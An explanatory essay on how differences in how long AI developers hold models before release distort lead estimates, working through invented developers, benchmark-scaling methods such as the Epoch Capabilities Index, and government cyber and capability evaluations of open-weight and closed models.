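# How unequal release lags distort measured leads between AI developers

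## What a lead is, and what happens between training and release

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, reach similar abilities at different times. A lead is the time between two companies reaching similar abilities, usually stated in months. Most estimates of leads use release dates, because outsiders can see when a model went on sale or became free to download but rarely when the developer's own staff began working with it.

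Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each build a model that can repair a certain class of software bugs equally well. Alder has its model on 1 January and releases it on 1 June. Birch has its model on 1 July and releases it on 1 August. An analyst who knows only the release dates will report that Birch trails by two months, when it actually trails by six. The release dates are correct, but the estimate is wrong because Alder kept its model private for five months and Birch for only one.

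The six months are the true lead, the time between when two developers first had a given capability internally. The two months are the measured lead, the time between their first releases of a model with that capability. Alder, which had the capability first, is the leader, and Birch is the follower. A model's holding period, or release lag, is the time from when it is usable inside the developer to its general release.

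In March of that invented year, no customer had seen Alder's best model. The internal frontier of a developer, or of a group of developers, is the most capable model it has, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that anyone has released. Real developers also have models stronger than any they have released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains with no intention of releasing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that such gaps between internal and released models could widen, since a company whose model speeds up its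 own research has a strong reason to guard it.

Some models therefore have no release date. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may use a model internally and then offer it to the public, or keep it internal permanently. This is a good reason to define leads by capabilities rather than models. If Anthropic never ships Model 2 but ships a later model that can do the same things, the lead is measured from the later model's release.

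### Equal ability and public access

Analysts judge whether two models are equally good using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is a measured lead, and does not directly indicate when any developer's staff first had the models.

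A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an open-weight release, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains, the developer makes the weights public, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and build on it. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, and they receive only the answers. The company can filter or limit those requests, or switch the service off.

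A model's release date can mean the day it launched or the day its weights became downloadable, and these can differ. Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights available for download on 27 July, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Those eleven days hardly matter when measuring a two-year lead, but they are almost a tenth of a four-month lead, so analysts have to say which date they used.

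### From the end of pretraining to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out in general terms how developers make a model. For one particular model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a system card in 2026 (a long technical document that accompanies a new model) with details of the steps on the way out of the company. Put together, the two give roughly this sequence:

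1. Pretraining ends. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips have adjusted the weights on a huge stock of text and other data. The product is a base model, with broad information in it but little reliability as an assistant.
2. Post-training makes the base model useful and safer. The developer trains it on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, tests it, and repeats this until the results meet its specifications. Anthropic saves "snapshots" along the way.
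3. Internal use begins, and staff give the model real work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.
4. Outside groups test the model for dangers. Those who tested Mythos Preview included government organisations, and they looked at cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, among other risks.
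5. A few partners get limited access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of them for defensive cybersecurity and did not make it generally available.
6. The developer announces the model, usually with its benchmark scores.
7. General release opens the model to any customer, or to anyone who cares to download it.

Real models skip stages or go through them in a different order. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, although announcement and release often happen on the same day. A developer can also release one model in two forms. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards lifted, only to trusted partners. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI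 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model, with a broad release for most purposes and access to its strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers. After a split release, a developer's programming ability may be public while its ability to attack computer systems is still private, so the two capabilities have different measured leads even though they belong to the same model.

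### Where the holding period starts

The holding period runs from when the model becomes usable inside the developer to its general release. Both endpoints are choices, and different ones would change the period's length.

The end of pretraining is a definite event and so a tidier place to start the clock, but the capability may not exist yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger pretraining runs alone. Two developers could therefore finish pretraining on the same day and still be months apart in what their models can do. Starting the clock there also makes every hold look longer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders put the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release. Part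 of that time must have gone into making the model usable, so counting all seven months as a holding period would treat an unfinished model as a finished one.

Measuring the release lag from a model's public announcement leaves out the time between the end of training and the announcement, which Epoch AI notes is often weeks or months.

Internal use is the better choice mainly because that is when a lead becomes useful. Once staff can use the model for coding or to generate training data for its successor, the developer has something its rivals lack, whether or not the public knows about it. Internal use can also have a known start date. Anthropic says it made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026.

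The words "early version" show that the line is still somewhat blurred. Anthropic ran most of its published evaluations on the final snapshot, and the February version may have been weaker. Dating the final scores to February could therefore credit the company with abilities it did not yet have, while waiting for the final snapshot ignores real use in between. A test of what counts as use helps, but does not fully solve the problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment by whether the model does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, engineering, safety evaluations or maintaining core systems. It rejects the common definition, which is based on whether only the developer has access, and keeps the term "unreleased models" for the wider class. A half-trained snapshot that nobody can yet put to work is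 unreleased, but its holding period has not started.

An analyst also has to use the same milestone to date both developers' models. Dating Alder's model from the end of pretraining and Birch's from the start of internal use would overstate the true lead, regardless of when either company released its model.

### Why developers hold models, and why they hurry

Safety testing is the reason developers give most openly for delaying a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, and a model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026),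 OpenAI promised more testing and security before any release, and slower development until the right safeguards were in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, adds that the company halted internal work on the model that did not meet its new controls. A safety concern can thus slow the internal frontier as well as delay the release. OpenAI did later release the model generally, and its *Safety overview* calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed", which leaves open the possibility that it had stronger models internally.

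Governments can lengthen the wait before release by asking to examine a model first. Constantin reports that government agencies were among those due to help test Astra.

Product work takes time even when nobody is worried about the model. A model is only one component of a service such as ChatGPT, which also needs an interface, content filters, web access and connections to other software.

A developer may also lack the computing capacity to serve a model to millions of people. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had models better than GPT-5 and "we just can't offer them" (Fortune, 2025). Chips can't be used for research while they are serving customers. An open-weight developer can avoid part of this constraint because others can run the model on their own hardware.

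Secrecy is harder to document, and the best evidence on it is indirect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, many of them from leading AI companies, about models good enough to speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Competitive advantage came up as a reason to withhold models in 12 interviews, and scarce computing capacity in 10. Six researchers raised the spread of capabilities to others, for instance through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the released one. The sample was not random, since the interviewers invited 182 people and spoke to 25. The answers are also forecasts about a special kind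 of model, so they are evidence of motives more than of behaviour.

Buck and Anders argue that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and evaluation, and that OpenAI probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again. A company confident of a solid lead would feel less of that pressure. If Buck and Anders are right, the holding period is partly an effect of the lead that analysts are trying to measure, which makes it hard to treat the two as independent.

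Developers have reasons to release models quickly, including attracting users and building a reputation. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese developers first turned to open releases because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, a motive he calls practical rather than ideological. He also points out, in *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, that when the whole field is moving quickly, a model released a few months sooner looks better because it faces weaker competition at release.

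Participants in 10 of the interviews by Field and colleagues cited financial pressure as a reason to release. One participant, a startup founder, thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow.

These pressures affect some developers more than others. Lambert wrote in November 2025 that Chinese labs release their models "way faster" than American ones. He guessed that, among American labs, Anthropic takes the longest, sometimes months, and OpenAI is somewhere in the middle. That ranking may now be out of date. But if the order is even roughly right, the companies that analysts most often compare hold their models for different lengths of time before release.

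## How leads are estimated from benchmark scores and release dates

Analysts measure a lead by scoring models on a common scale, then using release dates to find when the leader first offered a model that scores as high as the follower's current one. Both steps involve choices that can change the estimate by months, even if no developer ever keeps a model private. An error from unequal holding periods matters only if it is large enough to distinguish from the effects of those choices.

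### Putting models on one scale

Today's best models get nearly everything right on 2023 benchmarks, and 2023 models would score close to zero on today's hard benchmarks, so neither set is useful for comparing the two generations. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

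The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) chains benchmarks together to compare models that were never tested on the same one. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a newer one, those scores show how much harder the newer one is. The chain has 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers chess as an analogy. A player has a rating, and a chess puzzle can have one too, so the difference between them predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. In the ECI each model has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$. Each benchmark also has a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three like this:

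$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, so raw percentages are a poor way to compare leads across benchmarks.

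Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but other quantities need not grow in proportion to it. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

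The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or training compute. A late release therefore leaves a model's ECI unchanged and affects only the date that an analyst later attaches to it.

A model's score can also change when other models get new results, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, and 146.5 in the data it published in May 2026.

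### From scores to months

With every model on one scale, an analyst can plot two rising step lines over time, one for the best closed model's score at each date and one for the best open-weight model's. The vertical distance between the lines is the score gap, the difference in points on a given date. The horizontal distance is the time gap, the number of months between the dates when the two lines reach the same score.

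The vertical distance is easy to read off. The horizontal one requires a decision about when two uncertain scores match. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI went about it as follows:

1. Take a day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, and find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, so that some results appear twice and others not at all, and refit the whole index. Do this many times. The procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much each model's score depends on which results happened to be in the data.
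3. Compare the open-weight model with each earlier frontier model in every one of these refits. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, count it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was one that the open-weight model had caught up with in this sense. The days since then are the time gap for the chosen day.
5. Repeat for every day in the window and take the average.

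This procedure produced the four-month average mentioned earlier. A stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, raises the average to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The estimated gap for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on the rule used. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind on 28 May. But two points is a small difference given how uncertain both scores are. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December, the gap is measured from the release of the first clearly better model. If the first such model came out on 5 February 2026,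 the release date of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the gap drops to less than four months.

The estimated lead also depends on the date it is counted from. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the release of the first closed model at the follower's level, while Epoch AI counts from when that level stopped being the frontier. If Kimi K2.6 is treated as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro but not to Gemini 3 Pro's successors, counting from GPT-5.2 Pro's release gives a lead of five and a half months as of 28 May.

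The 5% rule favors the follower. When there is less data on a model, its score varies more between refits, so it can more easily come out ahead in 5% of them. Limited data therefore tend to shorten the estimated time gap. The strict rule avoids this problem but counts a lead of even a tenth of a point as real. Neither rule is obviously right, so four to six months seems a fairer estimate than four.

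The measured gap also depends on the day it is measured. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out and six months behind five weeks later, although its score had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until an open-weight developer releases something better, and then it drops. Averaging over many days smooths this out, but a gap reported on the day of such a release will always be near its lowest point.

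A given score gap also does not correspond to a fixed number of months. Epoch AI notes that 8 points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, twice the time gap that Epoch AI reports. Part of the discrepancy comes from the lenient matching rule, which affects the time gap but not the score gap. The rest arises because the frontier gains several points in some months and hardly any in others.

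An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found an average time gap of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a score gap of 7 points. It averaged across capability levels instead of days, and it covered a period in which the gap sometimes closed entirely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. Because the methods differ and the intervals are wide, the increase from 3.5 to four months is not good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a smaller ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026, but this doesn't show that open-weight models caught up, because it covers a single day and Mozilla says the gap resets every release cycle.

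### What missing models do to the estimate

Epoch AI says its May figures may understate the true gap for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Second, the index covers only models with enough public scores, and "Leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models". Missing models can also make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch AI's May data list DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, without an ECI, so its performance could not shorten the measured gap.

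The effect of a missing closed model depends on which gap the analyst is measuring. Epoch AI's four months is a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. That was the backward-looking gap in January 2025 and also the forward-looking gap in September 2024, though nobody could have known the forward-looking gap at the time.

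Policymakers and defenders usually care more about the forward-looking gap, since they want to know when today's best capabilities will spread. This gap is also harder to estimate without bias. No follower has matched the leader's newest achievements yet, so these have no catch-up time to average. An analyst who averages only the achievements that have been matched leaves out some of those that take longest to match.

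The two invented developers can again illustrate how a hidden model affects each measure, using ECI-style scores. Alder releases a 140-point model on 1 January and a 150-point model on 1 May, each as soon as its staff can use it. Birch releases a 145-point model on 1 September. Alder passed 145 points on 1 May, so Birch's backward-looking gap is four months.

Now suppose that Alder's staff have also been secretly using a 160-point model since 1 July. The backward-looking gap is still four months, whether or not Alder ever releases the new model, because Alder still passed 145 points on 1 May. But the score gap is 15 points rather than 5, and the forward-looking gap is also larger. If Birch gains two points a month, it needs seven and a half months to reach 160 points, compared with two and a half to reach 150.

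The caveat about unreleased models affects Epoch AI's 8-point gap more than its four-month gap. If outsiders could test Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, the score gap would probably grow, but the dates on which closed models passed the level of today's open-weight models would not change. A backward-looking gap understates the lead when the leader delays releasing the model that first passed the follower's level. If Alder's staff had been using the 150-point model since 1 February, Birch would really be seven months behind.

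The same distinction explains why a small time gap can coexist with a large score gap. In June 2026, yaroslavvb looked at an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and yaroslavvb points out that the 3.4-month figure doesn't reflect this nine-point gap.

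### The United States and China

Epoch AI has also used the ECI to compare countries. From 2023 until about the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The procedure again looks backward from each day, but it uses a different matching rule, which counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

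The 14-month maximum comes from a single long wait. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

Epoch AI notes that the US–China gap closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. However, the two averages are calculated differently. The US–China series includes the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 and uses its own matching rule. It also excludes Meta's Llama models from the followers because they are American, whereas the open-versus-closed comparison includes them. The three-month difference between the averages, seven months for China and four for open-weight models, therefore mostly reflects these differences in method and is not a reliable measure of how far China trails the open-weight frontier.

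### Who chooses the tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses a simpler version of the same mathematics. Each model has a capability, and each task, rather than each benchmark, has a difficulty. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two, so there is no slope. CAISI weights cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and reports the results on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

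In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at about 800 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives it roughly twelve times the odds of success on the same task. To convert points into months, CAISI fitted trend lines through each country's most capable publicly released models and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Because the trend lines include only publicly released models, this is a measured lead like the others.

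DeepSeek's technical report suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. The gap was wider on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published, where the scores were 44% and 60%. On a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, they were 46% and 63%.

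A government tester might have reasons to rate a foreign model poorly, so it matters how CAISI chose its tests. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions do not show that its five domains are the right ones, but they make it hard to attribute a six-month difference to careless testing.

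Anyone can read the tasks in a public benchmark, while the makers of a private benchmark keep its tasks to themselves. One way to compare the two kinds is to set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measure the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. On 17 benchmarks, with about 110 usable crossings, this method gave a gap in 2026 of roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. On both kinds, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and grew afterwards.

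The threshold method needs no common scale or statistical model, so it is a useful check on the ECI. But few benchmarks cover every important model, so someone has to judge in each case whether an untested model would have reached the threshold sooner. The first model to reach it is also likely to have had a lucky run, which favours the side that enters more models, usually the closed side.

Epoch AI's explanation for the longer gap on private tests is that open-weight developers may work harder at raising their scores on public benchmarks. Test questions can also leak into training data. In either case, a public score overstates how well a model handles new tasks, and private tests give a more accurate figure.

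Two effects would make the gap on private benchmarks look too long. First, people who run these benchmarks often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and faults in the hosting can make a model look slightly worse than it is. Second, private tests are not equally private for all developers. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and closed developers' servers have handled ARC-AGI tasks during testing. These effects probably do not explain the whole gap, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and still found a wide difference between its own tests and DeepSeek's.

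### Different leads for different abilities

A developer can be close behind in one field and far behind in another. The clearest evidence comes from cyberattacks, where governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can freely download a model with a dangerous ability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2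 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore reports a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they may look slightly weaker than they are.

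CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's four-month estimate, because a model can match February's best models in June and still be far behind June's best. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its testing history, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that the four-month estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jumps.

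The most recent cyber estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It uses a version of the ECI based on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can build working attacks from known weaknesses. The estimated gap is larger than AISI found on its short tasks and about the same as it found on its ranges. The tests are too different for the two results to show whether the gap grew between June and October.

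Lyptus Research got a similar estimate with a different method, according to The Decoder. It measured how long a human would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete, and found open models 5.7 months behind. It also found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to ten million lengthened the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A lag estimate can thus depend on how much computing the tester allows each model, which is why CAISI holds that amount constant across models.

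Epoch AI found in September 2026 that open-weight models were about seven months behind at using photographs to work out how to assemble IKEA furniture. This suggests that the long lags are not limited to hacking.

### How far the choices move the answer

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend line on the main Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap between open-weight and closed models would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the date very seriously, and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average gap was almost perfectly flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

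It helps to compare estimates that differ in only one choice. The table leaves out comparisons between different periods because the actual gap may have changed.

| What changes | Shorter time gap | Longer time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule, on the ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, if the open-weight model is ahead in at least 5% of refits | 6 months, if its central score must be higher |
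| Benchmarks used for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 2 months, on DeepSeek's selection | 8 months, on CAISI's suite |
| Public or private benchmarks, threshold method | 4 to 6 months, public | 8 to 10 months, private |
| Type of cyber test for GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months, short tasks | Almost 7 months, cyber ranges |
| Day of measurement for Kimi K2.6, strict rule | 5 months, on release | 6 months, five weeks later |

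Changing the matching rule shifts the estimated lead by about two months, and switching between public and private benchmarks shifts it by about four. Letting a developer pick its own tests shifts it the most, by six months, and is the easiest of the three problems to avoid.

A difference of two or three weeks in holding periods would hardly be noticeable. But a difference of four months, like the one between Alder and Birch in the first example, would be as large as both the effect of switching from public to private benchmarks and Epoch AI's estimate.

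More work also affects the two kinds of error differently. If analysts write new private tests, run every model themselves and agree on a matching rule, their estimates should become more similar. But CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI all take their dates from the same public releases. If the leader held its models back four months longer than the follower did, all three estimates could agree perfectly and still be wrong in the same direction.

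## How a difference in holding periods shifts a measured lead

A developer that first has a capability internally on date $c$, and holds it for a period $h$, releases it on date $c + h$. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower, the true lead is $c_F - c_L$. The measured lead is the time between the two releases:

$$(c_F + h_F) - (c_L + h_L) = (c_F - c_L) + h_F - h_L$$

The measured lead is the true lead plus the follower's holding period minus the leader's. It is therefore too small when the leader holds its model longer than the follower does, too large when the follower holds longer, and accurate when the two holding periods are equal.

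Analysts start with the measured lead and want the true one, so they need the same equation turned round:

$$\text{true lead} = \text{measured lead} + h_L - h_F$$

Suppose Alder has a new capability on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and Birch has the same capability on 1 July and releases it on 1 September. The releases are four months apart. Alder held its model for four months and Birch for two, so Alder's true lead is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 months.

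The error doesn't grow with the lead, so it distorts short leads the most. A two-month difference in holding periods is half of a four-month measured lead, but only a seventh of the 14 months that, by Epoch AI's figures, passed before a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4.

The derivation assumes that Birch's internal date doesn't depend on how long Alder holds its model. If Birch could catch up only by learning from Alder's released model, a longer hold by Alder would also delay Birch, and the equation would need another term.

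### A long hold can reverse the order

The follower releases first when the leader's holding period exceeds the follower's by more than the true lead. Suppose Alder has the capability on 1 January and releases it on 1 July, while Birch has it on 1 March and releases it on 1 April. Alder's true lead is two months, but its measured lead is 2 + 1 − 6 = −3 months, so outsiders will conclude that Birch is three months ahead.

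The company that released second had the capability first if its holding period exceeded its rival's by more than the measured lead. Release dates alone are therefore enough to calculate what difference in holding periods would reverse the order. For GPT-4, a Chinese developer would need to have held its model over 14 months longer than OpenAI held GPT-4, which is hard to believe. But a small difference in holding periods could reverse a lead of a few weeks.

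Moonshot AI may not have been the first developer to reach Kimi K3's level of web coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the top American models available at the time, in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Moonshot was therefore publicly first in that one ability on 16 July. If an American company had released an equally good web coder on 16 September after four months of internal use, and Moonshot had held K3 for one month, the American company would have had the ability on 16 May and Moonshot on 16 June. These holding periods are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both building newer systems in July, so an American model that was already better at web coding could have existed without outsiders knowing.

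### The holding periods that count belong to the matched models

The equation uses the holding periods of the two models that an analyst has judged equally capable. These models may have come out many months apart, and the leader's model is usually not its newest.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a preliminary ECI for Kimi K3 and placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. That gives a measured lead of 4.4 to 5.3 months. To convert it into a true lead, one would need to know how long OpenAI held those two models the previous winter, and how long Moonshot held K3 before July. The time for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private is irrelevant here, because K3 scored well below it.

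DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, so the holding period to add to the 4.3-month lead in *How far behind are open models?* is o1-preview's, which ended in September 2024. OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it when R1 came out. It is easy to use o3's holding period by mistake, because the hidden models that people hear about are the newest ones. That period belongs in a comparison with whichever later model matched o3.

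For Moonshot, that later model was Kimi K2.5. In the May 2026 data from Epoch AI, o3 has an ECI of 147.3. Kimi K2 Thinking fell short of it with 145.6, and K2.5 passed it with 148.2. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026, so the measured lead is 9.4 months. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Assuming that the model it announced was as good as the one it released, it held that capability for at least 3.8 months, and the true lead is at least 13.2 months minus however long Moonshot held K2.5. A one-month hold at Moonshot would make it about a year. For the measured 9.4 months to be right, Moonshot would have had to hold K2.5 for nearly four months too. (The match itself is shaky, since a one-point difference is well inside the error margins of both scores.)

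A release also ends the holding period only for the capabilities the released model has. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. If the cheaper model is weaker, the company is still holding the capabilities lost in distillation, which have no release date yet.

### Four comparisons between two developers

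David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States led China by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A month later, after K3 came out, Nathan Lambert at Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months. K3 accounts for some of the difference, but "lead" can also mean several things. Each developer has an internal date and a release date for a capability, so four different intervals between a leader and a follower can be called the lead. The table gives all four for Alder and Birch, whose holding periods are four and two months.

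| Leader's date | Follower's date | Formula | Alder and Birch | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | true lead + $h_F$ − $h_L$ | 4 months | How long customers wait for the follower to offer what the leader already sells |
| Internal | Internal | true lead | 6 months | Who is ahead in research, and by how much |
| Internal | Release | true lead + $h_F$ | 8 months | How long defenders with early access have before anyone can get the capability from the follower |
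| Release | Internal | true lead − $h_L$ | 2 months | How long defenders without early access have before the follower itself has the capability |

Customers can't buy an unreleased model, so a comparison of what they can buy on a given day needs no correction for release dates. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off access to it for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable in Arena's web development ranking, so a Chinese model became the best one there that customers could use. By December the American models on sale were well ahead again. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a score of 47. Part of that gap comes from a change of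 tests in late October. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world before the change and now ranks twelfth.

For research, the comparison has to use the dates on which each developer has the capability internally, because neither release changes what the developers' own staff can use. Alder's staff have the capability from 1 January and Birch's from 1 July.

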